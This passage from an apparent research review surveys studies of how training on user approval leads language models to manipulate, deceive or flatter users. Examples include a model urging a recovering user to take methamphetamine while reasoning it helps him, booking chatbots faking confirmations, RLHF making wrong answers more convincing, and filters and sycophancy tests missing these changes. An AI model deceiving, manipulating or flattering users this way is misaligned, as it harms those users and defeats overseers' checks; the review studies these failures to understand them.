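In its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one example, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days worries that he is too tired to keep his job. The model reasons that he needs a small dose to stay employed and that validating his beliefs will keep him coming back. When the notes describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model instead plans to help him avoid a relapse. The researchers call this kind of justification "RL-induced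 motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding reasons for what they already want to do.

They then tried to rule out any such justification. According to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug, and he had always been against taking it. In 19 of 20 responses the model still recommended the drug, sometimes reasoning that the doctors were wrong and once misreading the notes to mean that he would die without it. Openly exploitative reasoning occurred only rarely.

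This makes it harder to catch manipulation by reading a model's reasoning, since a reader looking for bad intentions would mostly find good ones. The reasoning is also weak evidence about what the model was doing, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produces an answer.

### Safety data and filtering

The researchers tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix examples of safe behavior into every round, taken from two public collections of human judgments, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. This reduced the harm slightly in some environments but helped little overall, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data. In theory, mixing in fixed data should limit how far a policy drifts if that data covers the same situations, but general safety data may contain little about what to do when a booking fails.

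The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. There were four versions:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful responses.
- The judge received a long list of principles covering matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded everything above 2.
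- The researchers used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do, instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best, and using them together did not combine their advantages. When the chatbot helped people make bookings, filtering stopped it from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. Without filtering, the trained chatbot made up the details of a $50 pass. With filtering, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The user might never learn why the chatbot had recommended waiting, whereas they would eventually find out that the pass did not exist.

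The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. It still missed much of the subtle steering in booking-assistance and action-advice, so those conversations remained in the training data. GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards, and a stronger judge might have caught more of them.

A better judge might not fix what happened in the other two environments. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. The researchers' post suggests that the model extrapolated. Among the borderline conversations that passed the filter, the slightly worse ones still received higher ratings, and training may have pushed the model further in that direction. If so, besides removing every harmful example, developers would have to make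 sure that users do not consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable responses, which is much harder to check.

### Tests that missed the change

A developer might hope to detect the problem before releasing the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran two existing tests of sycophancy, one on factual questions and one on feedback about a user's work, and a test of how readily a model produces toxic text. They report the scores, where lower is better, in the conference version of their paper.

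| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

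The booking model had learned to deceive users, yet it scored the same as before training. The action-advice model scored better than the original on all three tests while persuading more people to do harmful things. Safety data considerably improved the therapy-talk model's scores but didn't make it much safer for the users it had learned to target, so these tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

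The tests contained nothing to identify a susceptible user, which may explain why the targeted model passed. The researchers guessed that adding a description of a gullible user to each question would reveal much more. But testers would need to know which cue to add, and in the favorite-color experiment the cue was a liking for red. A language model could also look for harmful behavior in conversations like those used for training. This worked for the obvious cases in therapy-talk and political-questions, but outsiders generally don't have access to such conversations.

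### How realistic the simulated users were

The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the prompts. In the conversations about overspending, they told the model playing a susceptible user to rate responses as someone who wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The prompt for the other users described someone who wanted to be talked out of it. The experiments can therefore show that a chatbot learns to find and exploit a weakness in the ratings during training, but not how common such weaknesses are in ratings from real people.

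Williams and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the action-advice setup unrealistic because users who take the harmful action always enjoy it, and they note that a real booking tool would not fail every time. No real people took part in their study. Collecting ratings from the public after every round would have been expensive, and exposing people to these chatbots could have been unethical. They point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human evaluators in less sensitive tasks.

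The main defense of these experiments is that only a small minority of real users has to resemble the simulated ones, since the model can learn to target that minority. This is plausible, but the model must also be able to recognize those users. In the simulation, a note about a user's character reliably indicated that the user liked encouragement. Real people are less consistent, and many never rate anything. More data could make up for some of that noise, but the experiments do not show how much a developer would need. The case is stronger for the booking-assistance experiment because it depends less on personality. Most people would be pleased to hear that their booking had succeeded if they had no way of knowing otherwise.

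### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Later work used simulated audiences to study competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the audience from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model, in a single round, to imitate the messages that the majority preferred.

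In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages. This training deliberately gives the system a model of humans. On average, this version won slightly more often than plain imitation, though not in every case.

El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. To check whether the models did, they used GPT-4o to look for several kinds of undesirable content in messages about products, candidates and stories that had not appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each kind.

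| Content | Qwen before | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, imitation | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
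| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Most of the figures rose, but many of the changes are small. Across the 1,024 products in the test, the number of Qwen's pitches that contained misrepresentation rose from about 9 to about 15 under imitation. Its pitches won barely more often than before, so the extra misrepresentation did not bring it more sales. "Disinformation" is defined narrowly here as any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. For example, one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

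The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models trained on approval still won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language still increased. However, disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

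*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies competition over proposals, which is closer to what happens at a decision point. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client chooses between their proposals. In some runs the instructions explicitly allow the agents to misrepresent their costs or abilities, while in others they do not mention deception. Even in those runs, the agents are told to persuade the client that they are the best choice. The battery system would have no such instruction, so any tendency to persuade would have to come from elsewhere, such as training on the engineers' answers.

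El and Zou also tested whether their results held for real people, though only for sales. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products. In each pair, Llama wrote one description before training and the other after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56 percent), close to its advantage with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated the choices as independent even though each person made many of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than it appears.

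Misrepresentation rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of Llama's pitches, far too little to explain most of that six-point lead. The rest must have come from changes that the check for misrepresentation did not flag. Some of the new descriptions may have been clearer, and others may have made the same product sound more appealing. Asking people which description makes them more likely to buy cannot distinguish between the two.

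## Experiments with human subjects

Researchers can use questions with known answers to tell whether a model's messages have become clearer or only more appealing. If people accept more of the model's answers after training, researchers can check whether more of those answers are right.

### More approval, no more right answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators to test whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, even though no developer intends this.

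Their first task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, picked an answer and argued for it. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One predicted how people had judged arguments of this type. The other was more general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses.

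The second task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of about 34 tests per problem. There were too few human judgments of such programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward agreed with the evaluators' judgments almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with one another.

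For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. They had the passage, but could read perhaps a fifth of it in that time. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

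| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken judgments, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row counts only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it measures how convincing the errors were. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes for the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the trained model, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. With only ten evaluators, the programming result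 barely reached statistical significance.

After training, the models' errors were harder for evaluators to catch. On a question about open-access journals, the original model argued vaguely for the wrong answer, while the trained model supported the same answer with invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program.

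This fits the definition of learned persuasion well, because people accepted the outputs more often even though the outputs did not get better. It would also be hard to detect from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on that activity, which had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

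### The missing stories

The reading result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

The code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86 to 88 percent of cases it did not. The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, almost the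 only way to earn a higher reward was to sound right.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits on the reward model were deliberate. They argued that people with little time cannot check every claim against a long document, and that judges in earlier experiments had not read the full stories either. They added that cutting off long texts is common in training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They still consider the deception unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of this and that the judges in the earlier experiments had other aids.

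The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the model. Many people approve work they can't fully check, including the battery engineer, who won't repeat two days of simulations before answering. But the battery system has run those simulations. If a developer found that a model had been answering questions about stories it never received, they would fix the fault rather than train on the answers.

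Chandna and colleagues revised the original experiment for one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to 50 percent.

They also ran the new model with the old faults restored. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that the missing text mattered a great deal. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. The cut stories therefore can't fully explain the original decline. The newer model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

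That definition of reward hacking is also strict. A model whose reward goes up while its accuracy stays near chance may well have learned to sound more convincing. Only human judges could show whether it had, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. In their successful run, the model still got 28 percent of the questions wrong, and nobody measured whether those wrong answers had become more persuasive.

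Even if they had, the model might have misled people less often overall. Suppose evaluators accepted 47 percent of wrong answers before training and 70 percent afterward, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49 to 72 percent, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would fall from about 24 to 20 percent.

The programming result has held up better, mainly because nobody has rerun the experiment. Around a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model could write no more than 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but are unsure how strongly models respond to it in standard training on annotators' ratings.

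### When it pays to be right

Some simple arithmetic suggests why the missing stories made such a difference. Let c be the share of proposals that are right, a the rate at which people accept right proposals, and f the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is then

$$A = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Training can raise the acceptance rate by making more proposals right or by making the wrong ones more convincing. Suppose half of the battery system's proposals are right, and engineers accept 65 percent of the right ones and 45 percent of the wrong ones. If ten more proposals in every hundred were right, the acceptance rate would rise by only two points, because the engineers can hardly tell right proposals from wrong ones. If half were still right but engineers accepted 55 percent of the wrong ones, it would rise by five points.

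Better checking reverses this. If engineers accepted 95 percent of right proposals and 5 percent of wrong ones, the same gain in correctness would raise the overall acceptance rate by nine points, while more convincing errors would still raise it by five. Convincing errors also matter less when there are fewer errors. Once 90 percent of proposals are right, raising the acceptance rate of the wrong ones by ten points raises the overall rate by only one point.

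In the original reading experiment, the model could hardly raise c, and the reward model could not have detected an increase. When Chandna and colleagues removed both obstacles, the model became more accurate. Persuasion may therefore develop mainly where a model can't learn to win approval by being right. Two experiments with small models can't establish this as a rule, but they suggest that a developer should ask whether a system can learn this at a given decision point. When the engineer chooses between the film and the cracks, neither she nor the system knows which will improve the battery, and they may not find out for months. Her answer is therefore closer to the verdict of a judge who hasn't read the story than to that of one who has.

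### Training a system to persuade

Other researchers have deliberately trained systems to persuade. Their experiments show how much a system can learn about persuasion from people's reactions, but can't show whether persuasion would develop unintentionally.

An early example used framing directly. Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing*, trained a system to sell cameras. The customer chooses among five models, and the system tries to sell camera A. By framing, the researchers mean emotionally charged praise or criticism of a camera, which leaves out order, omissions and defaults. At each turn the system picked one of 13 moves, such as asking a question, praising camera A or praising camera B. The reward was

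$$r = \frac{\text{Sat} + \text{PS} + N}{3}$$

where Sat is the customer's satisfaction, PS is whether they would end up choosing camera A, and N is how natural the exchange was. A third of the reward therefore depended on something close to a query outcome.

The researchers trained the system in 10,000 conversations with a simulated customer, which they had built from 34 recorded role-plays with experienced salespeople. Thirteen people then talked to the system. A human operator behind a partition turned each move into a sentence, usually one from the recordings, and speech software read it aloud. Each participant also talked to a version that chose moves at random, a trained version that could not use framing, and a version in which a researcher chose the moves.

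The version with framing earned about as much reward as the human. The trained version without framing did no better than random moves, largely because it rarely sold camera A. In one conversation, the version with framing praised the zoom on camera B. After the customer agreed that B sounded good, the system said that camera A had almost the same parts as a single-lens camera at a more reasonable price. Praising the rival product was also associated with success in the recordings of human salespeople.

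The evidence is weak because only thirteen people took part, and they were pretending to buy a camera. The system also learned only when to use framing, since people had written the sentences. The comparison with the simulator is still useful because it shows that errors in this kind of simulation can hide persuasion as well as exaggerate it. The simulated customers made the version without framing look much better than it was and underestimated how well the framing version would persuade real people. Hiraoka and colleagues also gave equal weight to satisfaction and called their system cooperative. They would call a system rewarded only for its own goal "selfish", and a company that trained on acceptance alone would be building something closer to that.

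Far larger experiments have studied political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

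They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. They then used best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply and the one the reward model scored highest was sent. This made two open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the chatbot itself, so all the learning took place in the reward model. People's reactions must therefore have been regular enough for a model to predict what would persuade them.

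Commercial models gained only 0.63 points from the same procedure. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar, leaving the reward model little to choose from. This agrees with the theory that selection needs variation. In a separate test, they trained the open models to imitate roughly 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and found no significant gain. One round of imitation should have only a small effect, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of many rounds.

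The more persuasive replies mostly contained more information. The replies chosen by the reward model added about one checkable claim per conversation, and across the studies' rhetorical strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values worked less well than instructions to give facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. With the simulated users, by contrast, knowing who was susceptible mattered a great deal. But those chatbots could choose which advice to give, whereas here the researchers had fixed the position to argue for.

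When the reward model chose the replies, they contained more false claims as well as more claims overall, and the share that were accurate fell by 2.2 points. The false claims do not seem to have made the replies more persuasive, however. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. If the battery system learned to persuade in the same way, its proposals might look more thorough. They would contain more figures, a slightly smaller share of which would be correct, and a reviewer looking for emotional language would find nothing wrong.

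Ordinary training may change persuasiveness even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The two were thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages of training. OpenAI has not described those stages in enough detail to show what caused it. Training on human approval is one possible cause, but any training that made the model more talkative or gave it more facts to draw on could have had the same effect.

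### How much presentation changes a choice

Learning to present options persuasively is only a problem if presentation can change what people choose. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants imaginary decisions. Some participants chose a product, and others chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as a conflict with another person. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI assistant.

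A neutral assistant tried to help the participant. A second assistant had a hidden goal of steering the participant toward a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant and 28 percent with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 36). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42 percent with the manipulative assistants and 13 percent with the neutral one.

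Giving the assistant tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. An assistant told only to reach a hidden goal found its own ways to persuade them. This matters for training on query outcomes because the reward also specifies a goal and leaves the method open. The tactics did make the hidden goal easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29 percent of participants who faced them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal.

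In the financial scenarios, 87 percent of people described the assistant with only a hidden goal as helpful, even though it was steering them. If a company asked its engineers whether they were satisfied with the system's proposals, engineers whom the system had misled could easily say yes.

Participants had nothing to lose, and people may think harder when they have something to lose. The neutral assistant also gave good advice, so the gap between the groups measures the difference between good and bad advice, not the effect of manipulation on someone deciding alone. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) used a real but low-stakes choice. Its 2,012 participants each chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a conversational agent. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so sponsored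 books were no better on average than the rest. Persuasion by the agent nearly tripled how often people picked a sponsored book.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI has not changed opinions on the large scale that results like these have led some people to expect. He accepts that the best models now persuade better than champion debaters and professional canvassers, by about 5 points across nearly 20,000 conversations. But he finds no evidence of comparable effects outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

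A field experiment helps explain the difference. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

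Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

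The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so its effect may have been weak because people encountered little of the argument. At a decision point, the system raises the subject itself, and the engineer has to respond before the work can continue. In that respect she is more like the people in the open conversation. But she knows a great deal about batteries, whereas most people have not studied economic policy, and her expertise might make her harder to persuade.

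Expertise gave little protection against persuasion in the closest existing test. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the study of what causes what. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice program. The task included four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favored. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

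The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, and many of them had started out with a different view. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent when it agreed. Afterward, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

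Anthropic ran this small study on its own product. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to come from chance or from choices made during the analysis, though its cause is less clear. Some analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, while others may have agreed because both options were reasonable and agreeing was quicker. Since either option was defensible, following the agent was not a mistake.

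It would, however, make the analysts' answers a poor source of reward. The agent won acceptance at a high rate whichever option was chosen by the coin flip, so a developer who trained on those answers would reward both recommendations almost equally and learn very little about which was better. Acceptance was already at 86 percent, so better wording could raise it by at most 14 percentage points. With so little resistance to overcome, training on these answers might select for persuasion slowly.

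The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Analysts backed expansion to all farms 54 percent of the time when the agent favored that option and 36 percent when it favored the alternative. This gap could be due to chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues explain that this choice depended more directly on the numerical results and on a threshold set for the program. An engineer who can compare a proposal with a number may be harder to sway than one who must weigh two reasonable arguments.

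## What sycophancy findings show about human approval

Training a model on people's approval could teach it to be right, to agree with people or to persuade them, depending on which of these their recorded answers reward. Researchers know most about agreement. They have looked for it in the human preference datasets that developers use to train reward models, and have compared how people rate more and less agreeable assistants.

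### The 2023 finding

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on a piece of writing when the user said they liked it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 admitted to nonexistent mistakes on 98 percent of questions. A user's hesitant wrong guess lowered an assistant's accuracy by up to 27 percent. Assistants often went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one.

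Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which response people had preferred:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)}$$

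Here φᵢ is 1 if response A shows more of feature i, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they show it equally. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly that feature predicted people's choices. The model correctly predicted 71 percent of choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful responses. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone predicted their choices better than agreement did. GPT-4's instructions described that tone as confident, commanding or forceful, possibly at the expense of nuance. This was therefore early evidence that framing affects approval too.

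Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. The researchers concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause. A simpler version of this claim has since become common, that people like flattery, so human feedback teaches models to flatter.

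### Agreeing with people who are right

The 2023 analysis gave agreement the same weight whether the user was right or wrong. But an assistant should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They count agreement as inappropriate when a response endorses what users claim, want or believe about themselves but should have corrected it, qualified it or pushed back.

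One example is a tenant whose landlord ignored black mold until the tenant's daughter fell ill. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting fake reviews from multiple accounts. Sympathy is appropriate, but going along with the plan is not, even if the reply never explicitly endorses it.

The researchers used a language model to grade responses. It first judged how well-founded each of the user's claims was, then placed the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. To check the grader, three of the researchers labeled 299 responses themselves. The grader matched the majority on 275 of them. In all 24 mismatches, it had flagged agreement that the majority considered appropriate, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is, though this should matter less when comparing two responses to the same message. The grader also matched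 expert labels on 92 of 99 further examples.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on responses to their own messages. Community Alignment, designed to capture diverse values, contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table compares the responses people preferred with those they rejected.

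| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People's preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. If human feedback taught flattery because people generally like agreement, they should prefer it broadly, including when the user is wrong. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. People also tended to avoid responses that contradicted a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, this tendency was about twice as large as the preference for inappropriate agreement.

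The datasets differed most when users were wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters thus strongly favored validating these claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored correcting them. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim and seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that which responses preference data favors depends on who chooses, what they are judging and what instructions they receive.

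The preference may be stronger than these figures suggest, because random grading errors usually make a real difference look smaller. Two other language models graded many of the same pairs, and any two of the graders gave the same verdict on which response was more agreeable, or whether they tied, in only 54 to 61 percent of pairs. Even so, both of the other models also rated the preferred responses as more agreeable on average in all three datasets.

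### How a weak preference can grow

In most pairs, either both responses agree inappropriately or neither does, so people's choices between them can't show a preference for inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred response agreed inappropriately in 8.8 percent of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 6.4 percent. So when exactly one response agreed inappropriately, people chose it 58 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment.

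A reward model that reproduced the 58 percent would score inappropriate agreement 0.32 higher, and the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues implies that training would then make such agreement more common. If 20 percent of responses contained it at the start, the share would rise to 26 percent at a pressure of 1 and 55 percent at a pressure of 5. At a pressure of 5, the share would reach 42 percent with Chatbot Arena's preferences but only 21 percent with Community Alignment's. These calculations assume that all inappropriate agreement has the same advantage and that training reaches the exact optimum. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the preference data, so they can't say how large the increase would be in practice.

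If most users in a dataset are right, people will have good reason to reward agreement, but the model may learn that agreement itself earns reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility without testing it. Soubki and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic experiment, where models trained on mostly correct suggestions went on to follow wrong ones. If the battery engineer's hunches were usually right, training on her answers could likewise produce a system that supports her wrong hunches too.

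### Automated judges and user profiles

Training can also reward agreement with users without human ratings. Developers can have a language model score responses against written criteria, and those criteria may reward agreement by accident. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had a language model write grading criteria for each without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony favored responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

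They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with criteria that emphasized each value and, separately, with criteria that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent when the criteria emphasized the value and 36.9 percent when they emphasized its opposite. The difference was 2.95 points, up from 0.34 points after 10 steps. It was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. Training with a neutral judge gave a rate of 37.9 percent, so about two of the three points came from emphasizing the values and one from emphasizing their opposites.

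The researchers chose values likely to cause the problem, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but can't show how common it is. With 20 randomly selected values, the effects went in both directions.

A larger increase occurred without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages from fictional users. Each message contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

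A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the effect depended on the profile describing the user. It was also weaker when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to criticism, compared with 14 percent from users who invited it.

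The fictional users expressed their preferences more clearly than real people do, so the effect of profiles is probably smaller in practice. Still, a battery system that keeps notes on its engineers has profiles of this kind, and the notes could make its recommendations more agreeable even if the engineers' answers were left out of training.

### Whether people like assistants that validate or steer them

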